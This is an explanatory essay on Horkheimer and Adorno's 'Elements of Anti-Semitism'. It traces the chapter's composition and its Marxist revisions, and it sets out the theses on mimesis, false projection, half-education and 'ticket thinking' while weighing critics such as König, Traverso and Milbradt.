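# "Elements of Anti-Semitism" in Dialectic of Enlightenment: Ticket Thinking and the Loss of Judgment

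## What is "Elements of Anti-Semitism", and how did it come to have a seventh thesis?

"Elements of Anti-Semitism" is a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a work of social philosophy that Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) and Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) wrote in American exile during the Second World War. Its numbered theses are in effect short essays, which approach the hatred of Jews through politics, economics, religion, bodily disgust and paranoia. The first version, from 1944, had six theses. Horkheimer and Adorno added the seventh for the printed edition of 1947, where they argue that people now accept hatred of Jews as one item on a ready-made political list.

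Horkheimer and Adorno both belonged to the Institute for Social Research, which Horkheimer directed. It began in Frankfurt as a center for research in the Marxist tradition and left Germany after Hitler came to power. From New York, it kept publishing its journal in German until 1940. Horkheimer (1940) explained the change to English in a foreword, writing that philosophy, art and science had lost their home in most of Europe and that the Institute now wanted to devote its work to American social life. In the spring of 1941, Horkheimer moved to California to write a long-planned book on dialectics. Adorno followed, and the book became a joint project.

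### The claim of the book

In the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (2002, translated by Edmund Jephcott for Stanford University Press), Horkheimer and Adorno say they wanted to explain why humanity, instead of reaching a truly human condition, was "sinking into a new kind of barbarism". Their answer depends on an unusually broad use of the word "enlightenment", by which they mean the whole advance of thought that aims to free people from fear and make them masters of nature. Homer therefore belongs to its history as much as Voltaire does.

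Horkheimer and Adorno worry about this program's pursuit of mastery. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of experimental science, hoped that knowledge would give humanity command over nature. Horkheimer and Adorno agree that it did, but they add that such knowledge serves whoever holds it, and that the radio and the dive bomber have succeeded the printing press and the cannon. The domination of nature also extends inward. Their example is Odysseus, who lies awake in his own house while the maids slip out to his enemies, beats his breast and orders his heart to be patient. He survives because he can subdue his own impulses. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that control over the outer world and control over oneself both serve self-preservation, but that both also involve loss.

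The book's main thesis is that "myth is already enlightenment, and enlightenment reverts to mythology". Myth is already enlightenment because it names things and explains where they come from, and its rituals are attempts to influence what happens. Science later dismisses these stories and accepts as real only what people can calculate and use. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that this restores the idea of fate, which science was supposed to destroy. Just as the hero of a myth cannot escape the oracle, modern people learn to see every event as an instance of a law and to adapt to what exists, including society, as though nothing could be otherwise.

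Horkheimer and Adorno hold that freedom is inseparable from enlightenment, though they admit that they assume this rather than prove it. They want enlightened thinking to include reflection on its own destructive side, not to be given up. The chapter on anti-Semitism deals with the return to barbarism "in reality", as the preface puts it, and no longer only in ideas. If they are right, the irrationality of the persecution of the Jews came from the kind of reason that already ruled, rather than being left over from a time before enlightenment.

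### Writing, dating and authorship

The chapter was a late addition to the book. By the end of 1942 the opening chapter was finished and others existed in draft, but there was no preliminary work for one on anti-Semitism, according to the political theorist Helmut König in *Historischer Materialismus und Antisemitismus*. The Institute had been researching the subject in separate projects. In the summer of 1943 Horkheimer and Adorno wrote up the theoretical part of that research and decided to include it in the book. In May 1944 they circulated the book as a duplicated typescript of about 500 copies, titled *Philosophical Fragments*, in honor of their colleague Friedrich Pollock's fiftieth birthday. The exile publisher Querido in Amsterdam printed 2,000 copies in 1947 under the present title.

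Horkheimer and Adorno disliked the question of who had written what. When a critic in Basel named Adorno as the author of the "Elements", Adorno corrected him and called the claim nonsensical in a 1949 letter to Horkheimer. Gunzelin Schmid Noerr, the book's German editor, nevertheless reviews the evidence in his afterword to the Stanford edition. According to an oral account that goes back to Adorno, Horkheimer drafted the chapter and Adorno revised it heavily. The surviving documents fit this account: Horkheimer's papers contain numerous fragments, mostly with corrections in his hand, but only a few notes and a six-page draft by Adorno. In 1968, however, Adorno recalled that the two had "literally dictated" the chapter together. Three of the pages are in the handwriting of his wife, Gretel Adorno, who was probably taking dictation, so both accounts may be partly true. Leo Löwenthal, a colleague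 since the Frankfurt years, worked with them on theses I to III, as they acknowledge in the preface.

Thesis VII survives in several typescripts that Horkheimer corrected by hand. Three pages by Adorno, "Remarks on Thesis VII", are kept with them and dated September 4, 1946, so some version of the thesis existed by then. That version cannot be much older than the autumn of 1944, because the thesis mentions diplomatic breakfasts at Dumbarton Oaks, the Washington estate where the Allies began planning the United Nations in August 1944. The first six theses were written in the middle of the extermination, and the seventh, at least in its final form, after Germany's defeat. In his remarks Adorno complained that the book had passed over the same kind of thinking in Soviet communism, where, he wrote, the thesis applied "in its classical form".

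### From an economic explanation to a wider one

Four years before the chapter, Horkheimer (1939) had explained anti-Semitism quite differently in *The Jews and Europe*. He started from the premise that nobody could understand the new anti-Semitism without understanding National Socialism, and that nobody who kept silent about capitalism should talk about fascism. He argued that German liberalism had collapsed and left a mass of unemployed people whom the market could no longer absorb. A new bureaucracy of industrial managers, officials and officers organized them by force, and government took over the functions of the market. The Jews' economic position had rested largely on banking and commerce, so it fell with the market. A minority without economic weight was easy to blame for every misfortune and to destroy. In Horkheimer's view, the purpose of doing so was to win the masses of other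 countries for National Socialism through propaganda.

This explains how a group could lose its protection, but does much less to explain why anyone would want to kill its members. A reviewer in New Politics calls the economic argument a double nonsense, because capitalism cannot exist without trade and because the decline of trade has nothing to do with Nazi anti-Semitism. The first objection is fair against the claim that trade was dying out, but less so against the claim that the state was taking over its functions, and the second is more serious. König also considers the essay a failure, and describes its position as the "pretext" view, in which anti-Semitism is merely a way to distract people from the crisis of capitalism. Horkheimer and Adorno attack that view in the opening lines of the chapter, so König reads the attack as partly self-criticism.

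By then Adorno had begun to look elsewhere for an explanation. In February 1938 he wrote to Horkheimer that the Jews remaining in Germany would be exterminated, since no country would take in people who had lost all they owned. In a letter of September 1940, which König also quotes, he speculated that anti-Semites see in the Jews a memory of nomadic life, before humanity knew labor. Settled peoples had forbidden themselves that memory, and Adorno traced anti-Semitism to this prohibition. He offered no historical evidence for this bold guess, but it shifted the question from what the persecutors gained to what they had given up, which would become the focus of the chapter.

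### State capitalism, and the wording of 1947

This change grew out of a dispute within the Institute about what kind of economy Nazi Germany had. Willem van Reijen and Jan Bransen reconstruct it in a commentary printed with the Stanford edition. Pollock, the Institute's economist, had at first followed Marx in expecting capitalism's growing productive power to conflict ever more sharply with private ownership. By the early 1940s he had concluded that the state could manage the conflict. Under what he called state capitalism, prices, wages and profits still existed but no longer determined what was produced. In the totalitarian form, which he found in both Germany and the Soviet Union, the top officials of business, state and party merged into a new ruling class. The United States had a democratic form. In both forms, owners of capital were reduced to drawing an income, and economic problems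 became administrative ones. It followed that politics now took priority over the economy, which would no longer generate the crises from which Marxists expected change.

Franz Neumann, another member of the Institute, whose *Behemoth* (1942) studied the Nazi state, thought the term "state capitalism" contradicted itself. Either Nazi Germany was capitalist and market, competition and profit still operated, or the state determined economic life and the word "capitalism" no longer applied in Marx's sense. He pointed to Nazi regulations that had left competition and profit in place, and argued that the contradictions of capitalism had grown worse. He conceded that politics had gained ground and that everything now depended on control of the state apparatus.

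The dispute at first mattered less to the question of anti-Semitism than one might expect. Neumann regarded the Jews as a scapegoat useful to those in power and, as König reports, was therefore certain that the regime would never permit their extermination. According to New Politics, he even criticized Horkheimer's 1939 essay for making too much of anti-Semitism. The extermination refuted him on this point, though it does not show that he was wrong about markets. Pollock's theory did not predict the extermination either, but it weakened the assumption that whatever a regime does must profit somebody. This allowed Horkheimer and Adorno to take seriously a persecution that served no economic end.

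The debate also affected the text. In a note added in June 1947, Horkheimer and Adorno said that the book contained no essential changes apart from the new thesis, but Van Reijen and Bransen, who compared the two versions, call the changes significant. By Schmid Noerr's count, more than half of the altered passages originally contained Marxist terms. In thesis I, "proletarians" became "workers" and "capitalism" became "the existing order". Horkheimer and Adorno also cut a sentence from the 1944 text that identified a society in which rage would no longer look for victims as the classless society.

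Schmid Noerr attributes the changes in vocabulary both to caution, because exiles had reason to fear making political enemies, and to a distaste for terms that Soviet officials repeated by rote. Van Reijen and Bransen think caution cannot explain everything. The word "monopoly" disappeared from nearly every important passage, as one would expect if Horkheimer and Adorno had accepted Pollock's view that politics now governed the economy. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that Horkheimer and Adorno had abandoned Marx. In a 1946 discussion Horkheimer still spoke of holding fast to the radical impulses of Marxism, and thesis III makes little sense without Marx's account of exploitation.

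### Theses I to IV

Thesis I compares two views of the Jews. Fascists see them as the "antirace", which must be exterminated for the world to be happy. Liberals see them as a group united only by religion and tradition. Horkheimer and Adorno call both views true and false at once. The fascist view is true only because fascists have made it so, by turning the Jews into the target of all the destructiveness that a bad society produces. When fascists describe Jews as power-hungry, they are describing themselves. The liberal view is true as an ideal but false as a description, because it treats the unity of humankind as already achieved and so excuses society as it is.

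Thesis II argues that ordinary anti-Semites gain almost nothing. The seizure of Jewish property mainly benefited those at the top. For the common people anti-Semitism is "a luxury", and showing them that it does not pay only makes them cling to it harder. They do, however, get the collective's permission for their rage. The thesis traces this rage to the promise of human rights, which offered happiness even to people without power but remained a lie in a society divided into classes. Those cheated by the promise suppress their wish for happiness and hate anyone who seems to have it fulfilled, such as the banker with his money or the intellectual who is spared physical toil.

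Thesis III is the most Marxist of the four. In it, Horkheimer and Adorno argue that the anti-Semitism of the business class serves to hide the fact that exploitation takes place in production. The factory owner pays workers less than their work is worth to him, but wages look like a fair exchange. Workers discover how little they have received only when they compare their pay with the prices in the shop, so they direct their anger at the merchant. Horkheimer and Adorno describe him as the bailiff of the whole system, who collects the hatred due to others. European societies had for centuries confined Jews largely to trade and finance, the "circulation sphere" of Marxist theory, so Jews were blamed for the entire economy. Much of the 1939 essay survives in this thesis, as one element among several.

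Thesis IV is about religion. Modern nationalists claimed to care only about race, but two thousand years of Christian hostility to Jews had not disappeared. Horkheimer and Adorno trace this hostility to an uncertainty within Christianity. The church promises salvation to those who follow its teaching but cannot guarantee it. Some Christian thinkers, including Pascal and Kierkegaard, acknowledged this openly. In their account, believers who repressed the doubt hated the Jews as people who knew better, and needed to see those who had refused to believe come to worldly ruin as confirmation that they themselves were saved.

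Theses V and VI then go beneath economics and creed, to bodily aversion and to the projection of one's own impulses onto others.

### A chapter few people read

The book had little success at first. The 1947 printing was still on sale in 1961. When a new edition was discussed that year, Pollock reread the text and advised against mass circulation, mainly because of its unguarded language. Students read it in pirated copies until Horkheimer and Adorno allowed a reissue in 1969. König (2016), in *Elemente des Antisemitismus*, cites an earlier bibliography that lists only ten German publications on the book up to then, plus six prompted by the Italian edition of 1966. Most of the sixteen were short newspaper reviews.

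The book's fame brought the chapter little attention. Three collections of essays on the book, from 1987, 1989 and 1998, do not discuss it. The standard histories of the Frankfurt School, as the Institute's circle came to be known, mention anti-Semitism but not prominently, and a 1982 monograph on the Institute's analysis of fascism omits the subject. König finds that specialists on anti-Semitism are hardly more interested in the chapter. Social scientists prefer the Institute's surveys because speculation on this scale is difficult to test, and historians of anti-Semitism seldom use theory of any kind. Micha Brumlik calls the chapter pioneering work but adds that its authors were neither historians nor scholars of Judaism and that it has no solid basis in historical sources.

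König argues that anti-Semitism broke Horkheimer and Adorno's confidence in Marx's economics. Schmid Noerr gives more weight to other experiences of those years, above all the revolution that never came, the defeat of the workers' movement by fascism, and Stalin's rule in the East. The late date of the chapter fits Schmid Noerr's account better, because Horkheimer and Adorno had finished the opening chapter, which already contained their critique of reason, before they began writing the "Elements".

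## How does the chapter connect the control of nature with the persecution of Jews?

The economic and religious motives in theses I to IV help explain why people blamed Jews, but they do less to explain why anti-Semites so often speak of physical disgust, or why refuting their beliefs seems to have no effect. Horkheimer and Adorno discuss the disgust in thesis V and the delusion in thesis VI, and trace both to the way human beings learned to control nature, including their own impulses.

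### From freezing in fear to calculation

Thesis V begins with Wagner's Siegfried, who tells Mime, the dwarf who raised him, that he simply cannot abide him. Siegfried gives no reason, and Horkheimer and Adorno consider this the stock reply of all anti-Semites. They call such an aversion an idiosyncrasy. In English the word usually means a harmless quirk, but in German it can mean an insurmountable revulsion toward certain people or things, as Silva and de Caux (2019) point out in *Uma pré-história filosófica do antissemitismo*. The screech of a stylus on slate or the sweat on a hard worker's forehead can set it off. It feels natural because the body reacts involuntarily, with hair standing on end and muscles stiffening.

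Horkheimer and Adorno see this stiffening as a remnant of the oldest form of self-protection. An animal in danger can save its life by freezing, which makes it resemble the lifeless things around it. They call this imitation of one's surroundings mimesis. Their mythical example is Daphne, the nymph who became a tree to escape Apollo.

According to thesis V, people began to organize mimesis and use it deliberately in magic. Work later replaced magic, and people changed things instead of imitating them. Work requires a person to keep things at a distance and stick to a purpose, so rulers and educators suppressed whatever tempted people to lose themselves in their surroundings. Horkheimer and Adorno mention the religious ban on images, the exclusion of actors and Roma from respectable society, and the schooling that "cures" children of childishness. They believe the self formed through this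 discipline, by hardening itself against the urge to imitate.

The sequence ends with technology, where Horkheimer and Adorno again find the imitation of lifelessness. People working through a formula carry out its steps in a fixed order, whatever the formula is about, though they do not hold their bodies still as a frightened animal does. According to thesis V, technology adapts to lifelessness "by automating mental processes" and turning them into blind sequences. On this account, people first sought control over nature to escape fear, but society has preserved that fear as a constant pressure to work and survive, and individuals pass the pressure on to nature around them and in themselves.

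### Disgust, and permission to imitate

People who have gone through this training no longer notice what they gave up. They see it only in others' gestures of touching, nestling, soothing and coaxing, or in a seller's flattery and a debtor's pleading. Such gestures seem embarrassing and out of date where impersonal rules govern most dealings. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that these gestures disgust the observer because they are familiar. They show a fear the observer had to forget to get by, and an impulse the observer still has.

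This would explain why anti-Semites constantly mimic the voice and hand movements they take to be Jewish, instead of keeping away from what disgusts them. Horkheimer and Adorno explain the pleasure in this mimicry by the sense of smell. When we look at something, we remain separate from it, but when we smell something, we are wholly absorbed in it for a moment. Civilized adults therefore consider sniffing at things low and animal-like. Yet anyone who sniffs out a bad smell in order to get rid of it may sniff freely and enjoy it, because the respectable purpose excuses the forbidden pleasure. In the same way, people who hunt for supposedly Jewish traits in order to stamp them out may indulge the impulses they condemn.

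Fascist leaders gave this permission on a large scale. Hitler gesticulated like a clown, and Goebbels talked as glibly as the Jewish agent whose murder he was recommending. Both did in public what their followers had forbidden themselves. Horkheimer and Adorno interpret the drumming, the death's heads and the monotonous slogans as organized imitations of magic, or "the mimesis of mimesis". Similarly, in their interpretation, the old accusation that Jews committed ritual murder let people entertain their own craving for bloody rites, and what these people then did to the Jews was worse than anything they had imagined. In König's reading, anti-Semites fight the temptation by giving in to it. Fascists used the suppressed impulses, which might have fueled a revolt against domination, to support it.

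Horkheimer and Adorno do not recommend a return to spontaneous imitation, or mimesis. They write that only activity, not mimesis, can end suffering. Cohn (1997), in *Esclarecimento e ofuscação*, nevertheless finds in the anti-Semite's mockery a deformed trace of a better way of thinking, one that comes close to what is different without making everything alike. Thesis VI starts from the opposite of mimesis. In false projection, people make their surroundings resemble themselves instead of making themselves resemble their surroundings.

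### Projection with and without reflection

False projection means attributing one's own unacknowledged impulses to someone else. Anti-Semites who crave power, for example, do not admit this to themselves. Instead, they believe in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged record of a Jewish plan to rule the world, and feel that they are acting in self-defense when they attack Jews. Horkheimer and Adorno hold that all perception involves projection, so they do not contrast false projection with a neutral view of the facts.

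Horkheimer and Adorno develop this idea from Kant, who argued that the mind combines scattered sense impressions into one thing with various properties, an act he called synthesis. They conclude that to see a thing as it is, people must give back to it more than they receive from it. They add a biological explanation that is not in Kant, suggesting that projection goes back to animals' readiness to react to any movement, whatever the moving creature intended, because this helped them defend themselves and find food.

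Human beings learn to control this reflex as they learn to tell their own thoughts and feelings from those of others. They keep it in check through reflection, the awareness of one's own part in what one perceives. Silva and de Caux explain that, on this view, correct perception still involves projection but reflects on it adequately. Graf (2017), who reads thesis VI as a theory of knowledge in *The Topicality of Horkheimer and Adorno's "Elements of Anti-Semitism"*, also locates the fault in the missing reflection. Anti-Semites mistake their own contribution for a property of the Jews. They can learn nothing from meeting a Jew because they find only what they have projected.

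### Why every judgment claims too much

Controlled projection is harder to tell from false projection. Horkheimer and Adorno admit that no argument against a factually wrong judgment is absolutely compelling. Every judgment goes beyond impressions to make a claim about the object. A customer who says that a merchant cheated him has as evidence a price, a memory and perhaps a tone of voice, but he states the cheating as fact. Adding "probably" does not help much, because he then states as fact that it is probable. Even a cautiously worded judgment has to present its content as more than a passing impression, or it is not a judgment. According to thesis VI, truth has no degrees, unlike probability.

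In this limited sense Horkheimer and Adorno call every judgment paranoid, but they distinguish the healthy thinker from the paranoiac by how each responds when a claim fails. The healthy thinker qualifies the judgment and looks at the matter more closely, while the paranoiac clings to the failed claim, and the derangement lies only in this refusal to revise it. Argument has so little effect because reflection consists of doubt and correction, and so never feels as convincing as the illusion it dispels. Since truth cannot force agreement, the paranoiac can even demand equal rights for the delusion. Ordinary citizens, they observe, partly grant this demand when they admit that the anti-Semite is wrong but want the victim to be guilty too.

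Horkheimer and Adorno call paranoia "the shadow of cognition" because it depends on an ability that knowledge also needs. Scientists have to define a field, stop asking questions at some point and examine what lies within the boundary in detail. Paranoiacs do the same, often very acutely, but cannot think beyond the boundary.

This is a good description of how clever people can be deluded, but Horkheimer and Adorno go too far when they add that only philosophy escapes the illusion and that science remains at an earlier stage. A failed prediction can make scientists give up a concept, which is a kind of correction the paranoiac refuses. They also use "paranoid" for both the overstatement in any assertion and the delusion of being persecuted. The overstatement makes the delusion possible, but it does not follow that ordinary thinking tends toward the delusion.

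### Half-education

Horkheimer and Adorno use half-education to explain how the delusion could spread to whole populations. Half-education means treating limited, second-hand knowledge as the whole truth. Uneducated people may not know why they have lost their savings, but the half-educated cannot bear the gap between their own fate and the social laws behind it, so they reach for a formula that explains everything. Horkheimer and Adorno grant that there is some truth in their suffering, because society has shut them out of the experience and learning they would need. But the half-educated blame the intellect for this exclusion.

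Religion once gave such fears a common form. Horkheimer and Adorno follow Freud, who described neuroses as private attempts to achieve what societies achieve by collective effort. Someone who invents a system of hidden enemies on their own appears mad, but people who share such a system reassure one another. Thesis VI describes them as afraid to believe their madness alone. Its examples of modern substitutes for religion are as varied as theosophy, numerology, naturopathy, yoga and teetotalism, and Horkheimer and Adorno do not explain what teetotalism has in common with a belief in conspiracies.

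Horkheimer and Adorno also give economic reasons for the decline of reflection. Culture has become a commodity. People acquire it as information without being changed by it, and it mainly raises their price on the labor market. Big industry has absorbed independent business owners, and trade unions have come to manage the workers. Fewer people make their own decisions and take responsibility for themselves and their families, and Horkheimer and Adorno think conscience withers without such responsibility.

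The history of German anti-Semitism supports only part of this. In *Los marxistas y la cuestión judía*, Traverso (2003) discusses a 1932 study by an anonymous member of the German Communist Party's Central Committee that sorted anti-Semites into six groups, a typology he considers basically correct. Two of the groups were students and members of the professions. This fits the idea of half-education, which refers to how people hold their knowledge, not how long they went to school. But the list also included artisans, small traders and peasants, many of whom still worked for themselves. Horkheimer and Adorno could answer that these people were losing their independence, but then fear of losing it would explain their anti-Semitism at least as well as a withered conscience.

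### How much depends on the prehistory?

The path from the frozen animal through magic to the formula is speculation. Thesis V gives no anthropological evidence for it, and the likeness between an animal that plays dead and an engineer who follows a procedure is only an analogy, which does not show that one developed from the other. Thesis VI also contains the conjecture that natural selection favored the early humans in whom projection reached deepest into their rudimentary logic. Horkheimer and Adorno present this as a clarification in the language of that theory and cite no findings for it. Even König, who defends the book, says that its analyses would not hold up if specialists checked them, and that parts of the chapter are closer to sketches and associations.

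The chapter's account of judgment does not depend on any of this. Readers can use their own examples to test whether perception contains concepts and whether assertions go beyond their evidence. If both are true, it is reasonable to conclude that people who ignore their own part in a perception cannot correct it.

The link between the control of nature and persecution depends on the claim that people persecute in others what they have forbidden themselves. This is a claim about how people actually behave, and the example of the bad smell makes it plausible without proving it. If it is right, a civilization that demands strict self-control will produce many people who are ready to persecute somebody. That would still not explain why some of them do so while others with the same upbringing do not. Horkheimer and Adorno's answer is mainly political. Someone in authority has to lift the ban,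 and the choice of victim is left to chance "guided by the Party". They nevertheless call the Jews the predestined target, because Jews were visible and had lost the economic position that once gave them some influence.

### Does the chapter reduce anti-Semitism to psychology?

Traverso does not want to return to economic explanations of anti-Semitism, and he shows where these led the German Communists. In November 1931 their newspaper denounced Hitler as the savior of the rich Jews. In September 1933, with Hitler in power, a Communist press bulletin printed a letter from Berlin stating that German Jews could look to the future with hope as long as they had money. According to König, Traverso credits Horkheimer and Adorno with leaving economic explanations behind, but objects that they only replaced one single cause with another, psychology. König calls Traverso's objection simply untenable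 because the chapter discusses many motives and layers.

This reply is inadequate, because a text can discuss many layers and still treat one as decisive. König himself describes the chapter's central statement as the claim that, in the end, only a psychic energy can drive anti-Semitism. A better defense is that Horkheimer and Adorno give this energy a social origin. In thesis V people acquire their disgust through the discipline of work, and in thesis VI they lose the capacity for reflection through changes in the economy. Nový, in *K základním metodologickým problémům kritické teorie antisemitismu*, likewise finds that Adorno interprets the relation between the psychological and social sides of anti-Semitism on the basis of capitalism. Psychology is then one link in the explanation and not its starting point. Traverso's objection still has some force, because these two theses contain very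 little about the laws, institutions and decisions that turned a widespread aversion into a policy of extermination.

### Freud's premise

In Thesis VI, Horkheimer and Adorno rely on Freud for the more specific claim that the impulses people convert into aggression and project onto others are usually homosexual. Freud developed this view of paranoia in 1911 from the memoirs of Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge. In the version that Silva and de Caux reconstruct, a boy submits to his father for fear of castration, wishes to be loved by him and represses his hatred of him. When he is an adult, this hatred returns as a belief that others are persecuting him. The supposed persecutor is someone he once loved, or a substitute for that person. He has turned his love into hatred and attributes the hatred to the other person.

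Mainstream psychiatry no longer explains paranoia in this way. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in 1973, and its current criteria for delusional disorder do not include repressed sexual wishes. The premise is also politically objectionable because it suggests that the persecutors were repressed homosexuals, at a time when the Nazi state was sending homosexual men to concentration camps.

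Thesis VI can do without Freud's theory of homosexuality, though it would lose its explanation of why the delusion is so full of hatred. Horkheimer and Adorno say that paranoia gets its energy from the drives Freud described, but that it is so hard to refute because every judgment is uncertain. They even suppose that this uncertainty was originally the decisive factor. Their account of why delusions resist correction therefore doesn't depend on Freud's theory. They could explain the hatred through thesis V instead, where it comes from a temptation that people deny in themselves.

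The historian Anthony Kauders notes that two other psychoanalytic explanations, castration anxiety and envy of the Chosen People, deal with collective feelings but take their assumptions from individual psychology. Thesis VI has the same difficulty. Horkheimer and Adorno do offer a link between the individual and the group in their remarks on groups whose members confirm one another's delusions, but that link would apply to many kinds of shared error and is not specific to Freud.

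### The image of the Jews

In places, Thesis V reads as if Horkheimer and Adorno believed the stereotypes. They list the argumentative hands, the singing voice and the nose as features that anti-Semites imitate, which could still be a report of what anti-Semites see. But they also write, in their own voice, that past domination has branded its victims with undisciplined mimicry, and that children pick it up unconsciously from their elders, "from the Jewish rags-and-bones man to the banker". Here they treat a supposedly Jewish manner as a fact and try to explain it.

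But Horkheimer and Adorno also state that it makes little difference whether individual Jews really have these traits or whether others merely impute them. They make a similar reservation in Thesis VI, where they write that whatever Jews may be like in reality, their image suggests happiness without power, reward without work, a homeland without frontiers and religion without myth. The existing order can last, they argue, only if people who secretly long for these things learn to hate them. "Reward without work" is an old anti-Semitic accusation, which they turn into a promise.

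The reservation protects the theory of projection, which depends only on the image of Jews, but it does not justify the sentence about the rag-and-bone man. If the traits are imaginary, there is nothing to inherit and the sentence is superfluous. If some people do have them, the sentence still generalizes from a few individuals to a whole people, as anti-Semites do. The theory is stronger without that sentence. Jean-Paul Sartre, writing independently in 1944, also looked for the motives of anti-Semitism in the anti-Semite rather than in the conduct of Jews. On this view, people can hate Jews without ever having met one, and meeting one need not change their minds.

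## What is ticket thinking, and how does it replace judgment?

The anti-Semites of theses V and VI have a hatred of their own. They feel the disgust themselves, and they believe in the conspiracy because it suits their impulses. The last thesis of *Elements of Anti-Semitism* begins, "But there are no longer any anti-Semites." Horkheimer and Adorno, who published this sentence two years after the liberation of Auschwitz, meant that people still hated Jews but no longer arrived at that hatred as an opinion of their own.

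### The last anti-Semites

Horkheimer and Adorno add that the last anti-Semites were liberals who wanted to express antiliberal opinions. They are thinking of agitators such as Hermann Ahlwardt and a cadet-school teacher named Kunze. Ahlwardt was a pamphleteer and member of the German parliament in the late nineteenth century, and his appearances regularly caused an uproar. Kunze's meetings ended in brawls so often that people called him "Knüppelkunze", from the German word for a cudgel.

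These men drew their followers from the same groups as Hitler later did. But their followers felt both respectable and rebellious, and Horkheimer and Adorno call their grumbling "a distorted form of civil freedom". Hatred of Jews still competed with other motives, and people decided for or against it specifically. Horkheimer and Adorno even credit the beer-hall anti-Semites with some economic foresight, because they could still weigh the risks of a Third Reich against the advantages of tolerating Jews while remaining hostile to them.

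Horkheimer and Adorno are not praising the earlier anti-Semitism, since they write that mass murder was already latent in the beatings and that anti-Semitic views had always been stereotyped. They continue, "Today only that thinking is left", meaning that the stereotypes remain but people no longer decide whether to be anti-Semites. Borzuk, in *Mas não há mais antissemitas*, connects the change with the end of classical liberalism. Under liberalism, people still had some contact with what they judged and could weigh whether to become anti-Semites. Now they become anti-Semites the same way they choose anything else, regardless of what the choice means.

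### One list for everything

In American elections, a ticket is a party's single list of candidates. Voters may know nothing about most of the names, but they accept or reject the list as a whole. Horkheimer and Adorno claim that political ideas now come in the same form. A few lists contain all the main positions, and anyone who does not adopt one of them feels as futile as a voter for a splinter party. Anti-Semitism has become "a plank in the platform", one item in a party program. People who support fascism accept the persecution of the Jews together with the breaking of the unions and the crusade against Bolshevism.

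An example that is not in the book shows how much a ticket narrows voters' choices. Suppose a country is debating four yes-or-no questions: whether to restrict trade unions, whether to rearm, whether to raise tariffs, and whether to take away a minority's rights. Voters who judge each question separately can arrive at 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of views. If there are two parties and each offers one fixed list, voters can choose only two of those combinations. People who want both higher tariffs and protection for the minority may have to give up one for the other.

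So far, the example describes an ordinary drawback of elections, which voters can accept while privately disagreeing with half of their list. Ticket thinking begins when the list replaces their own combination of views. They then make one decision instead of four, and they may never have considered the minority.

Adorno still held this view when he lectured in the 1960s. In *Zur Bekämpfung des Antisemitismus heute*, he acknowledged surveys showing that the number of anti-Semites in Germany was falling. He attributed the decline to two obvious causes, an official taboo and the terrible fact that hardly any Jews were left there. He warned against taking comfort from the figures, because anti-Semitism was part of a ticket and not an isolated phenomenon. On this view, even when few people profess anti-Semitism, it can return with the rest of the ticket, particularly with militant nationalism.

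Thesis VII explains the attraction of tickets mainly by pressure, since members of every class have to absorb their share of guidelines or risk rapid ruin. Borzuk adds a psychological reason from the interview analysis in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a study of prejudice that Adorno wrote with three psychologists. Having to take positions on political and economic problems they do not understand makes people anxious. Stereotypes give them something to say when others expect an opinion and make them feel oriented.

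### Synthesis and blind subsumption

Horkheimer and Adorno describe the loss of judgment in Kant's terms. For Kant, knowledge requires both intuitions, which come from the senses, and concepts to order them. He wrote, "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." The mind overcomes both defects through synthesis, the act of combining intuitions with concepts, discussed in thesis VI. According to thesis VII, judgment now depends on "blind subsumption" instead of synthesis.

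Subsumption means placing a particular case under a general concept. All judgment involves it, and it is not wrong in itself. Milbradt (2013), in *Stereotypie*, agrees with the philosopher Christoph Demmerling that treating a loaf of bread merely as an instance of food does the bread no injustice. Subsumption is blind when the case cannot affect the concept. A doctor who suspects influenza but notices a rash that does not fit will look again and may give up the diagnosis. If the doctor instead copies "influenza" from a referral slip without looking at the patient, the doctor still places the patient under a concept, but the rash goes unseen and cannot change the diagnosis.

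In the better procedure, which Horkheimer and Adorno call the "active passivity" of cognition, people actively bring concepts to what they see and let what they see reshape those concepts. In ticket thinking this exchange stops, and blind intuitions and empty concepts come together "rigidly and without mediation", both in everyday life and, they say, in the social sciences. For Kant, intuitions and concepts were supposed to make up for what the other lacked. In ticket thinking, people attach an impression they have not understood to a word that has no content for them, so both defects remain.

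The words used in ticket thinking come from outside the person who uses them. Milbradt connects thesis VII with the book's chapter on the culture industry, Horkheimer and Adorno's name for film, radio, magazines and advertising run as standardized mass production. Kant had expected the mind to relate varied sense impressions to basic concepts in advance, a procedure he called schematism. Horkheimer and Adorno write in that chapter that industry now does this for people, as its first service to the customer. One of their examples is the German word *untragbar*, "intolerable". If the Nazis broadcast it over loudspeakers one day, the whole nation says it the next. People who repeat it need not ask what is supposed to be intolerable, or to whom.

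Milbradt therefore treats ticket thinking as a way of speaking rather than a hidden attitude. The speaker's words are settled before they help the speaker understand anything, and in the extreme case the speaker learns nothing new. An advantage of this reading is that researchers can observe speech, while they can only guess at inner states. The reading fits the passages on judgment well, including the remark that technical terms serve as "iron rations" now that language has decayed. It fits Horkheimer and Adorno's discussion of drives less well, because a speaker may never put drives into words.

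### From the poisoned arrow to the summary trial

Horkheimer and Adorno also give a brief history of judgment. At an early stage, judging meant deciding in an instant and shooting the poisoned arrow. Exchange and legal institutions then introduced deliberation. They do not explain how, but presumably traders had to compare goods and prices before they agreed, and judges had to hear the accused before they convicted. In late-industrial society, people fall back into "judgment without judging".

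In the English translation, deliberation gave the "judging subject" some protection from "brutal identification with the predicate". Cohn reads "subject" grammatically, as whatever the predicate applies to, which makes the comparison with law easier to understand. In the sentence "The accused is guilty", deliberation prevents people from identifying the accused with guilt until somebody has examined the evidence.

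Fascist courts abolished this delay when they replaced lengthy trials with accelerated ones. Milbradt notes that "judgment without judging" literally describes such trials, where the verdict is already fixed and the judges only carry it out. The phrase also applies figuratively to everyone who thinks in ready-made terms. Horkheimer and Adorno believe that the economy had prepared people for the new courts. Employers and managers expected thinking to "produce" something, as physical labor does, and distrusted any other kind of thinking as an old-fashioned luxury. Horkheimer and Adorno think this explains the growing stupidity on which anti-Semitism thrives.

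Horkheimer and Adorno connect blind subsumption directly with mass murder. Once concepts are labels applied without regard to the particular case, people label everyone as friend or foe, and anyone who is different has reason to be afraid. This disregard for the individual makes it easy for administrators to move whole ethnic groups to other regions and send people labeled "Jew" to the gas chambers. By then, Horkheimer and Adorno write, the old differences had largely disappeared, so officials needed elaborate questionnaires to determine whom the decree covered.

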